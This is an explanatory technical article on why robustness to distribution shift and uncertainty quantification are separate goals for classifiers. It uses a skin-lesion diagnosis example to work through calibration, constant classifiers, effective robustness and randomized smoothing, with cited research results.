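# Why robustness to distribution shift and uncertainty quantification are separate goals for machine-learning models

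## Performing well on new inputs and knowing when to doubt a prediction

A machine-learning model is robust to distribution shift if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from. It quantifies uncertainty well if it gives each answer a confidence score that is low when the answer is likely to be wrong. These are separate goals because making fewer errors is different from showing people which answers to doubt.

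A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. Suppose developers train one to diagnose skin lesions from photographs taken at one hospital, and a clinic in another city then starts to use it. For each diagnosis on the list, the classifier computes a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The diagnosis with the highest number is the prediction, and that number usually serves as the confidence.

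There are reasons to distrust that number even before the move. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that training mainly pushes a model towards correct labels, so a prediction scored at 99.9% is not guaranteed to be more likely right than one scored at 95%. They add that a classifier of this type cannot express "none of the above". If it is shown a coffee stain, it still has to assign the skin diseases probabilities that add up to 1.

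### What changes when a model moves

Let P be the distribution of the training images and their diagnoses, and Q the distribution of images and diagnoses at the new clinic. An input drawn from P is in-distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it more formally as any change in the joint probability of inputs and labels. Here that is P(x, y), where x is the image and y is the correct diagnosis, and different parts of it can change.

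*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, so that P(x) differs from Q(x), while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the new clinic might photograph lesions with smartphones where the old hospital used dermatoscopes, which are lit magnifying instruments. The pictures look different, but the correct diagnosis for any given picture does not change.

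The label frequencies can also change. In prior probability shift, P(y) changes but the way each disease looks, P(x | y), does not. Suppose 10% of lesions at the old hospital were melanomas but only 2% are at the new clinic, and the classifier gives a lesion a 20% probability of melanoma, which was accurate at the hospital. Bayes' theorem corrects this by multiplying each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The melanoma probability for the same image drops to about 4%, so the original 20% is more than four times the correct value at the clinic.

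Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a classifier for 419 skin conditions on 2,500 new cases from clinics around San Francisco. They counted a case as correct if a panel's main diagnosis was among the classifier's top three. The classifier scored 74% on photographs taken by clinicians and 71% on photographs taken by patients. When the researchers resampled the cases so that each condition was as common as in the development data, the scores rose to 84% and 79%. The classifier had not changed, so a good part of its error came from the mix of conditions rather than the photographs.

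In concept shift, the labelling rule P(y | x) changes because people draw the boundary between classes differently. The new clinic's pathologists might diagnose early melanoma where the old hospital's would have diagnosed an atypical mole. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs, because the training data contain no information about the new rule.

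Real distribution shifts rarely fit a single category. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* describes a network for 184 skin disorders that matched dermatologists on curated hospital images but did worse in two other settings, for different reasons. Poor image quality reduced its accuracy on pictures from an internet forum, where its first guess was right for 43.2% of the adequate pictures and 32.9% of the inadequate ones. It did worse on a telemedicine collection because the collection included disorders that were not in its training data.

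A model's accuracy can fall sharply on data from a new source. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classifiers, tested a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna on images from Barcelona, without retraining it. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. A 2026 review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, cites a similar result from a 2019 international challenge, where the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to the variety seen in clinics.

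Robustness, then, means high accuracy on Q. A small drop in accuracy from P to Q is not enough, because a classifier that gives every image the same label may have the same low accuracy on both.

### Two models after the same move

The table below shows two invented classifiers that both move from the old hospital to the new clinic.

| | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q | Mean confidence on P | Mean confidence on Q |
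|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

Model A is robust, since its accuracy falls by only two points, to 88%, when it moves from the hospital to the clinic. But it reports 99% confidence for every image, so its confidence can't help distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones. That figure was too high at the hospital and is slightly further off at the clinic. Model B is not robust, since four in ten of its diagnoses at the clinic are wrong, but its average confidence matches its accuracy in both places.

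A is the better choice when every image needs an answer and the clinic can accept 12 errors in 100. It doesn't help a dermatologist decide which images to recheck. If she has time to recheck 100 images out of 1,000, she would have to pick them at random and would find about 12 of the 120 errors.

B diagnoses poorly, but its confidence gives good warning that its performance has dropped. The clinic can compute mean confidence on its own images before anyone has established the true diagnoses, and a fall from 90% to 60% is a reason to take the classifier out of use. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) lists predicting a drop in performance as one of five distinct tasks that practitioners expect uncertainty scores to perform. Whether B helps with an individual patient depends on how its confidence varies across images, which the table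 doesn't show.

### Calibration, ranking and the detection of foreign inputs

"Knowing when one does not know" covers at least three tasks, and a model can succeed at any one of them while failing at the others.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency: of the predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Bouvier and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

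ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the accuracy in the bin and conf(b) is its mean confidence. Model A's predictions all have 99% confidence and fall in one bin, so its calibration error on Q is 0.99 − 0.88 = 0.11.

The table does not show whether model B's confidence can help find its mistakes. Suppose the model assigns 60% confidence to its prediction on each of 1,000 images from the clinic and gets 600 right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence cannot help find the 400 mistakes because it is the same for every image. Now suppose the model assigns 90% confidence on 500 images and gets 450 right, and assigns 30% on the other 500 and gets 150 right (this requires at least four possible diagnoses). Accuracy and mean confidence are still 60% and calibration error is still zero,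 but a dermatologist who rechecks the low-confidence half will now see 350 of the 400 mistakes. Calibration therefore does not guarantee a useful ranking of predictions by confidence. Nor does a match between accuracy and mean confidence guarantee calibration. If the model had got 300 right in each half, both averages would still be 60%, but the calibration error would be 0.30.

Ranking means giving likely errors lower confidence than likely successes, and it does not require calibration. If B reported 99% where it reported 90% before, and 98% where it reported 30%, its calibration error would rise to 0.385, but a cut-off at 98.5% would separate the two halves exactly as well as before. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that either ranking or calibration can hold without the other. Anyone who only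 wants to filter out doubtful cases can set the cut-off on a sample with known labels, without treating the confidence values as probabilities.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how well a model's confidence ranks its correct predictions above its errors. A selective classifier may refuse to answer, here whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. (Refusal with guarantees is harder, and the section on Rejectron covers it.) As the threshold rises, the curve plots accuracy on the answered inputs against the rejection rate, the share of inputs refused. For the version of B with two levels of confidence, accuracy starts at 60% and rises to 70% once B refuses a quarter of the images and 90% once it refuses half. Model A's curve is flat at 88% because it refuses images at random, which doesn't change accuracy on average. A common single-number summary is the probability that a randomly chosen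 correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. It is 0.81 for this version of B and 0.5, the value expected by chance, for A.

Jaeger and colleagues accidentally produced something close to a confidence that never varies. Their image classifiers were so confident that the computer, using the standard 32-bit precision, rounded many of the scores to exactly 1. With one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects, rounding errors affected 82% of the images. The ranking measure was 0.86, compared with 0.95 at double precision, although accuracy was 98.76% in both cases.

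Neither calibration nor a good cut-off has to survive a shift. Rudner and Toner note that no guarantee carries a model's calibration over to data meaningfully unlike its training data. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, moved a skin-lesion classifier to smartphone pictures and watched macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, fall from 74.27% to 54.92%. Calibration got worse too. The classifier's ability to rank images by how likely each diagnosis was held up comparatively well. *NeuroPlast* has a similar case in a chest X-ray model, which moved from Guangzhou to images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still ranked pneumonia patients above healthy ones most of the time, and it still caught 99.4% of the pneumonias, but it cleared only 59.4% of the healthy. Its cut-off no longer fitted the patients. (These rankings order patients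 by probability of disease, not predictions by probability of error, so they do not show that either model could pick out its own mistakes.)

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, those that come from somewhere other than P, is different from detecting wrong predictions. A classifier trained on dermatoscope images may correctly classify a smartphone picture of an obvious melanoma, even though the picture is out-of-distribution, and may misclassify an ambiguous mole from the old hospital, which is in-distribution. Bouvier and colleagues measured both tasks on seven tabular datasets covering subjects such as income and credit. For finding errors, the classifier's own top probability did about as well as any of the specialised uncertainty scores. For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, they all did badly, with none above 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Measuring the distance from an input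 to its ten nearest training examples, without using the classifier, reached 0.64. That is also weak, though the shifts were subtle, such as training on men and testing on women with the sex column deleted.

Doubt also has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the task. For example, two lesions can look identical in a photograph but be different diseases, and more training images will not settle which is which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, when the model has had too few examples like this one and more would help. The distinction is less clear in practice. Jaeger and colleagues expected a measure meant for epistemic uncertainty to do better on shifted data than one meant for aleatoric uncertainty, but it did not.

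### How separate research fields measured these tasks

Jaeger and colleagues start with classifier errors that go unnoticed. Preventing these errors requires a more robust classifier, while detecting them requires a confidence score that ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. The researchers found that work on prevention had a shared metric, accuracy, and many test datasets with realistic shifts. They also found four fields working on detection, with much the same stated aim but little in common in how they tested their methods.

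Researchers in misclassification detection measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, nearly always on in-distribution test images. Those in selective classification measure the errors that remain after the model declines to answer on some inputs, again mostly in-distribution. Studies of predictive uncertainty tend to use scoring rules such as the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability on the true label and so combines calibration and ranking in one number. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection test methods on classes absent from training and score them on how well they flag those images, regardless of whether the classifier erred. Jaeger and colleagues object to this last practice with the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed that was not in the training set, it is hard to say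 why a detector should get credit for rejecting the answer.

Measuring only how well a method detects errors can mislead, because some methods for producing confidence scores also change the classifier, so each method faces a different set of errors. ConfidNet, a network that learns to predict the probability of the true class, had ranked errors better than a simple alternative called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but also found that dropout made the classifier more accurate. To count both effects, they averaged the error rate among answered images over all thresholds. By this measure, dropout did better on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, with 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3%.

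They then compared methods from all four fields on six image collections, under several kinds of shift. No specialised method beat the plain top probability (with or without dropout) across the whole range. That baseline was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. For example, a method from out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, was good at detecting unknown classes but poor at detecting mistakes. When the foreign images were house-number digits that the developers had held out of training, it brought the average error rate to 12.4%, against 14.7% for the baseline. When the images showed unfamiliar sub-types of familiar categories, the rate was 15.9%, against 10.5% for the baseline.

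The exact ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears from those figures. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, reports a flaw in the averaged error rate he had recommended. At high rejection rates few answers remain, so a single confident mistake affects the average far too much. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve has the same flaw. The paper's replacement metric measures undetected errors as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, and using it substantially changed the ranking on five of six data sets.

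The invented classifiers also compare differently under the two ways of counting errors. Model A classifies all 1,000 images and makes 120 errors, which is 12% on either count. The version of B with two levels of confidence classifies only its more confident half and makes 50 errors, which is 10% of the images it classifies and 5% of all images, but the other 500 patients have to wait for a dermatologist.

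## The constant classifier

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a skin clinic and 50 of them have a malignant lesion. A classifier that labels every photograph "benign" is 95% accurate but detects none of the 50 cancers. A classifier that gives every input the same label is called a constant classifier. It is useful for checking definitions of robustness, because if it scores high on a measure of robustness, that measure leaves out something the clinic needs.

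### Three meanings of "robust"

The table shows how the constant classifier performs at two other sites with 1,000 patients each. The sister clinic uses different cameras but sees the same share of malignant lesions. The referral centre sees mostly suspicious cases, and 40% of its lesions are malignant.

| | First clinic (5% malignant) | Sister clinic (5%) | Referral centre (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
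| Answers that change if the photograph changes | None | None | None |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancers detected | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 400 |

If "robust" means that the output stays the same when the input changes, no classifier is more robust than this one. Blur, noise and deliberate tampering have no effect on its output. This property is called stability. The methods in the next section certify it for real classifiers, and they would certify the constant classifier on every image. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves how hard stability can be for other classifiers. It considers an attacker who can move a network's internal representation of an image any distance, but only in a random direction. If a classifier divides the space of representations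 between two or more classes and cannot refuse to answer, this attack succeeds about half the time or more on at least one class. The theorem does not cover the constant classifier, which has no boundary for the attacker to push an image across.

"Robust" can also mean that accuracy does not drop. The accuracy of "always benign" is the share of lesions that are benign, so it changes with the mix of patients but not with new cameras or lighting. It falls to 60% at the referral centre and would rise to 99% at a screening site where 1% of lesions are malignant. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on malignant lesions and the accuracy on benign ones, does not depend on the share of benign lesions. The constant classifier scores 0% on malignant lesions and 100% on benign ones, so its balanced accuracy stays at 50% at every site, the same as guessing.

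The clinic needs high accuracy on Q. The constant classifier's 95% accuracy at the sister clinic doesn't show robustness, because anyone could get 95% there by giving the same answer for every photograph. High accuracy on Q is evidence of robustness only if the task requires telling inputs apart, so it has to be well above the accuracy of the best constant answer. The constant classifier fails that test at all three sites.

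### Always forecasting 5%

A constant classifier can give probabilities too. Suppose it assigns every patient a 5% probability of cancer, which makes it a base-rate forecaster. At the first clinic it is perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the patients who get that forecast have cancer. But it is useless for deciding whom to biopsy, because every patient gets the same probability.

The Brier score separates these two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one, so lower scores are better. Grouping the patients by forecast splits the score exactly into three terms, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

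Brier = Σ_k (n_k / N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ_k (n_k / N)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here n_k is the number of patients with forecast f_k, o_k is the share of them who have cancer, N is the total number of patients and o is the share of all patients who have cancer. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, and it is zero when every forecast matches the cancer rate among the patients who received it. Resolution measures how far the cancer rate among patients with the same forecast lies from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on how common cancer is, so no forecaster can change it.

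The base-rate forecaster puts everyone in one group. At the first clinic its score is 0 − 0 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

Another forecaster uses the photographs. It gives 100 patients a 40% probability, and 40 of them have cancer. It gives the other 900 about 1.1%, and 10 of them have cancer. Its reliability is also zero, so calibration does not distinguish it from the base-rate forecaster. Its resolution is 0.0136, which lowers its Brier score to 0.0339. The change in score is small, but the practical gain is large, because a dermatologist who examines the tenth of patients with the higher probability would see four-fifths of the cancers.

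At the referral centre, the base-rate forecaster still assigns everyone a probability of 5%, and its score rises to (0.05 − 0.40)² − 0 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.1225 + 0.24 = 0.3625. It is now badly miscalibrated, because it predicts "benign" with 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, a calibration error of 0.35.

Someone who knows the new cancer rate can restore calibration by using Bayes' theorem to correct for the changed label frequencies. The correction turns the forecaster's 5% and 95% into 40% and 60%, and its score drops to 0.24. Its resolution is still zero, because a single number about the whole clinic can't show which patients are ill.

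### Never answering

A selective classifier that refuses every input makes no errors on any distribution or under any attack, but it is useless.

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) addresses this problem for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. It defines natural error as the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or refuses, and adversarial error as the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the classifier answers wrongly instead of refusing. A classifier that always refuses has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%. Training minimises natural error plus λ times adversarial error, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

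Whether this penalty is enough depends on λ. The always-refusing classifier has a total of 1 whatever λ is. A classifier with a natural error of 10% and an adversarial error of 60% has a total of 0.1 + 0.6λ, so refusing everything counts as the better solution when λ is above 1.5.

Penalising refusals also does not exclude the classifier that always answers "benign". Its natural and adversarial errors at the first clinic are both 5%, because no attacker can change its output. With λ at 1.5, its total is 0.125, far lower than either of the others. Rejectron sets an upper limit on refusals for inputs from P, but that would not exclude this classifier either, since it never refuses.

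### Requiring a minimum accuracy

Requiring good performance on P first excludes constant answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) does this for classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. To count as robust, a model must classify at least 75% of the standard test images correctly and keep at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. A constant classifier gets only 0.1% of ImageNet right, so it fails the first requirement.

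At the skin clinic, the constant classifier passes the same rule. Its 95% accuracy is well over the minimum and stays the same at the sister clinic. It would also pass anywhere that no more than 14.5% of lesions are malignant, since its accuracy there would be at least 85.5%, which is nine-tenths of 95%. The rule would exclude the constant classifier if the minimum applied to balanced accuracy, which is only 50% for this classifier.

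Requiring a model to keep a share of its accuracy can rule out even a good classifier simply for being more accurate on the standard images. CLIP-ViT-L-14, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, scored 75.5% on the standard images and kept 93.8% of that under natural shifts, so it passed. EfficientNet-L2 scored 88.3% and kept 80.7%, so it failed, although accuracy on the shifted images works out to about 71% for both models.

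### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes accuracy on P into account. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on Q by one point, so it is the more robust of the two if robustness means high accuracy on Q. But models that are more accurate on P usually do better on Q as well, and a model with 90% on P might have been expected to score well above 76%. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on Q and the accuracy one would expect from its accuracy on P:

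ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

The function β comes from ordinary models. Taori and colleagues took 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness, and converted their accuracies to a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, using logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). On that scale the accuracies on P and Q lay close to a straight line, which gives

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

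where expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

Few models rose above it. The researchers tested 204 models, including 86 with techniques meant to make them robust, and most of those techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it didn't help consistently. On ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the standard ImageNet test set, the best of the highly accurate models had ρ = 2.1 percentage points, while another model, trained on 300 million images, had ρ = −0.23 percentage points.

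Suppose that w = 1 and b = −0.5 for ordinary skin classifiers. A classifier with 95% accuracy on P should then get 92% on Q. The constant classifier, "always benign", gets 95% at the sister clinic, so its effective robustness is +3 points even though it ignores the photographs.

Taori and colleagues knew that ρ was not sufficient. A technique can raise it while lowering accuracy on both P and Q, so they added relative robustness, the change in accuracy on Q that the technique brings about:

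τ(f′) = acc_Q(f′) − acc_Q(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the model with the technique applied. The two measures do differ in practice. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but for one common architecture this training lowered accuracy on Q by an average of 8.5 points.

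On ImageNet, relative robustness would rule out the constant classifier, because replacing any decent model with it would lower accuracy by tens of points. At the sister clinic, however, replacing an ordinary classifier that scores 92% there with "always benign" gives τ = +3 points, so the replacement passes both tests even though the clinic stops detecting cancer.

Using balanced accuracy corrects τ, which becomes negative as soon as the ordinary classifier is better than guessing, but it does not correct ρ. If the same line described balanced accuracies, it would predict 38% on Q for a classifier with 50% on P. The constant classifier scores 50% on both, so it would exceed the prediction by 12 points. That prediction is meaningless because it extends a line fitted to useful models down to chance. Measuring effective robustness requires comparison models about as accurate as the model being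 tested.

It also needs a stable relation between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found one for many shifts. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy on the original test set explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later reproduction of it. But they found no such relation for Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images and Q is a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on P ranged from about 50% on Q, which is chance for two classes, to about 95%, so no single value of β(0.95) would have been a useful prediction.

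The result can depend on which data set counts as P. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned pictures from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models mostly had higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when P was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when P was a test set drawn from YFCC. They propose predicting accuracy on Q from accuracy on both test sets. In a similar comparison between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, this reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one shifted test set from 3.91 points to 0.56.

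A model can also have a high ρ because its training is unfinished. The 2021 paper *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tracked pre-trained networks as they learned a new task. Their effective robustness rose at first, then gradually disappeared towards the end of training, so a developer who selected for ρ alone would stop training early.

### Networks that drift towards a constant

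Ordinary neural networks can start to behave like the base-rate forecaster without being designed to. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) propose in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to move towards a constant value. That value is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output with the lowest average loss on the training data.

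Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. For the skin clinic, a constant forecast p therefore has an average loss of −0.05 ln p − 0.95 ln(1 − p). This is lowest where 0.05/p = 0.95/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.05, so the optimal constant is the base rate.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets, including everyday photographs, skin images, faces and Amazon reviews, with three different loss functions and five training runs for each model. They tested the networks on shifted inputs such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects and skin images of patients from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. Scores ranged from 0.5, when the two were indistinguishable, to 1, when they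 were perfectly separable. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant, for both images and text and for all three losses.

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. In the researchers' explanation, signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights than signals from training inputs do, so they shrink from layer to layer. The biases, which are the same for every input, then account for more of the output. When the researchers calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant.

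They also prove parts of this for a simplified type of network. In such a network, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the base rate only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the rest. This may not be true of a given dataset.

Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. Adversarially altered handwritten digits moved a network's outputs further from it and produced larger internal signals than normal digits did. When researchers blurred the faces in photographs, the estimates of an age-prediction network drifted towards the constant, but they drifted away from it when the researchers added speckled noise. The network gave higher ages to noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

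Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker. Distances to the constant are comparable between test sets only if the sets have about the same mix of labels. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could by itself have brought the outputs closer to the constant.

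Where the drift does occur, a network's confidence can still be a useful warning even as its accuracy falls. With ten equally common classes, the optimal constant is 10% for each, so confidence falls as the inputs become less familiar. At the skin clinic, however, the optimal constant is 95% "benign". A network that drifts all the way there on an unfamiliar photograph will assign 95% confidence to "benign", so a rule that sends predictions below 90% to a dermatologist will not refer the case.

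Kang and colleagues show how to make the constant output a cautious one. They train a network to predict the reward for each possible action, rather than the probability of each label, and then take the action with the highest predicted reward. In their example, a correct label earns 1, a wrong label earns −4 and a refusal earns 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so refusing is the best constant action. A network whose output drifts towards the constant should then refuse more often.

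It did so in tests on four image data sets. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting networks refused more inputs, while ordinary classifiers almost never refused. Both earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward-predicting networks earned more on shifted data. Kang and colleagues do not present this as the best method for refusing. The method gives no protection when the drift does not occur, as happened with adversarial inputs.

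The same rewards would not produce caution at the skin clinic. Always answering "benign" earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, which is more than the 0 for refusing, so a network that drifted to the constant answer would label every strange photograph benign. Refusal becomes the default only if the penalty for a missed cancer is more than 19 times the reward for a correct "benign". The default also depends on the label frequencies in the training data. If developers kept the original rewards and moved the network to the referral centre, the training frequencies would still imply an average reward of 0.75 per patient for answering "benign", but the actual average would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.

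## Guarantees that a prediction will not change: randomized smoothing and naive Bayes

The constant classifier is immune to adversarial examples, but a useful classifier needs another defence. Stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences, so researchers looked for guarantees they could prove.

Randomized smoothing proves that a prediction will stay the same under any change to the input below a certain size. Robustness quantification, a newer and less common method, measures how wrong the model itself could be before its prediction changed. Both methods give each prediction a number that measures its stability. Whether this number also helps to find wrong predictions is a separate question.

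### Voting on noisy copies

Take any classifier f and an image x. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify the noisy copy, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that wins most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before the winner can change. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image whose distance from x is less than

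R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or to change 1,000 of them by 8/255 each.

If σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a skin photograph "benign" and 10% "malignant", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. No change to the photograph smaller than 0.64 can therefore change the smoothed classifier's prediction to "malignant".

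The proof relies on a worst-case classifier: of all those that would give 90% "benign" votes at x, the one that loses those votes fastest as the image moves. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. After a move of length t, its share of "benign" votes is Φ(1.28 − t/σ), which is 75% at t = 0.3 and 50% at t = 0.64. Every other classifier that starts with 90% keeps at least as many votes. No larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone, because f might be the worst-case classifier. The theorem holds for any f, including networks too large to analyse directly.

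Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They then set pB to 1 − pA. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes are "benign", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. An attacker cannot alter the true winner with a change smaller than R, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure abstains.

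Smoothing also creates a distribution shift, because noisy photographs look very different from clean ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images.

With pB set to 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For a fixed σ, R increases with pA, so ranking predictions by certified radius gives the same order as ranking them by vote share. The radius therefore guarantees stability but adds no information, beyond the vote share, about which predictions are wrong.

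### Certified accuracy

A constant classifier gives every noisy copy the same class, so pA = 1, pB = 0, and R is infinite. In practice, sampling limits the radius that anyone can certify. Even 100,000 identical votes show only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius any classifier can get from that many samples, and the constant classifier gets it on every image.

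Counting certificates or averaging their radii would therefore rank the constant classifier first. Certified accuracy avoids this by measuring the share of original test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r. For radii up to the sampling limit, a constant classifier's certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. This accuracy is very low on ImageNet but 95% at the skin clinic, so certified accuracy also means little unless it is compared with the best constant answer.

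Many images can have a certificate and still fail this test. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10.1, a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set with 2,021 newer photographs. With ordinary Gaussian noise, 87% of the images had a radius above zero, but only 39% were correct with a radius above 0.3, and 24% with a radius above 0.5. Wrong answers explain only part of the drop, because half of the images had a radius of about 0.25 or less.

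Certified accuracy guarantees robustness against one restricted kind of shift. Suppose Q consists of the test images, each altered by a distance of less than r without changing its correct label. Then accuracy on Q is at least the certified accuracy at r, apart from sampling error, even if an attacker chose every alteration.

Training for stability can also accidentally produce a nearly constant classifier. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, studied an older method related to smoothing that adds noise inside the network. When they trained a model on photographs of house numbers with noise and adversarial examples at the same time, it collapsed to the class prior, and its output reflected only how common each digit was. Training with noise first and adding adversarial examples later prevented this collapse.

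### How noise shrinks decision regions

A larger σ allows larger radii, but it also changes which class wins the vote. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) studies how this affects a class's decision region, the set of all inputs that receive that class. The paper calls a region bounded if it fits inside a ball of finite size.

Suppose the region is a ball of radius s, in a space with d dimensions (one for each pixel value), and there are c classes. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing makes the region smaller when

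σ > s√c / √(2(d − 1))

and removes it altogether when

σ > s√c / √d

Gaussian noise moves a point by about σ√d, which grows with the number of dimensions d even when σ stays the same. Suppose one of two classes occupies a region of radius 1 in 50 dimensions. At σ = 0.2, noisy copies of the point at the centre land about 1.4 away, so nearly all of them fall outside the region and are classified as the other class. Even fewer copies of any other point in the region land inside it, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the region's class. The theorem guarantees this above σ = 0.2, but the researchers calculated that the actual threshold is 0.141. In three dimensions, the threshold is 0.651.

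Suppose a skin classifier labels photographs in a bounded region "malignant" and all others "benign". With enough noise, the smoothed classifier becomes a constant classifier that labels every photograph "benign", and its certified radii are as large as the sampling allows.

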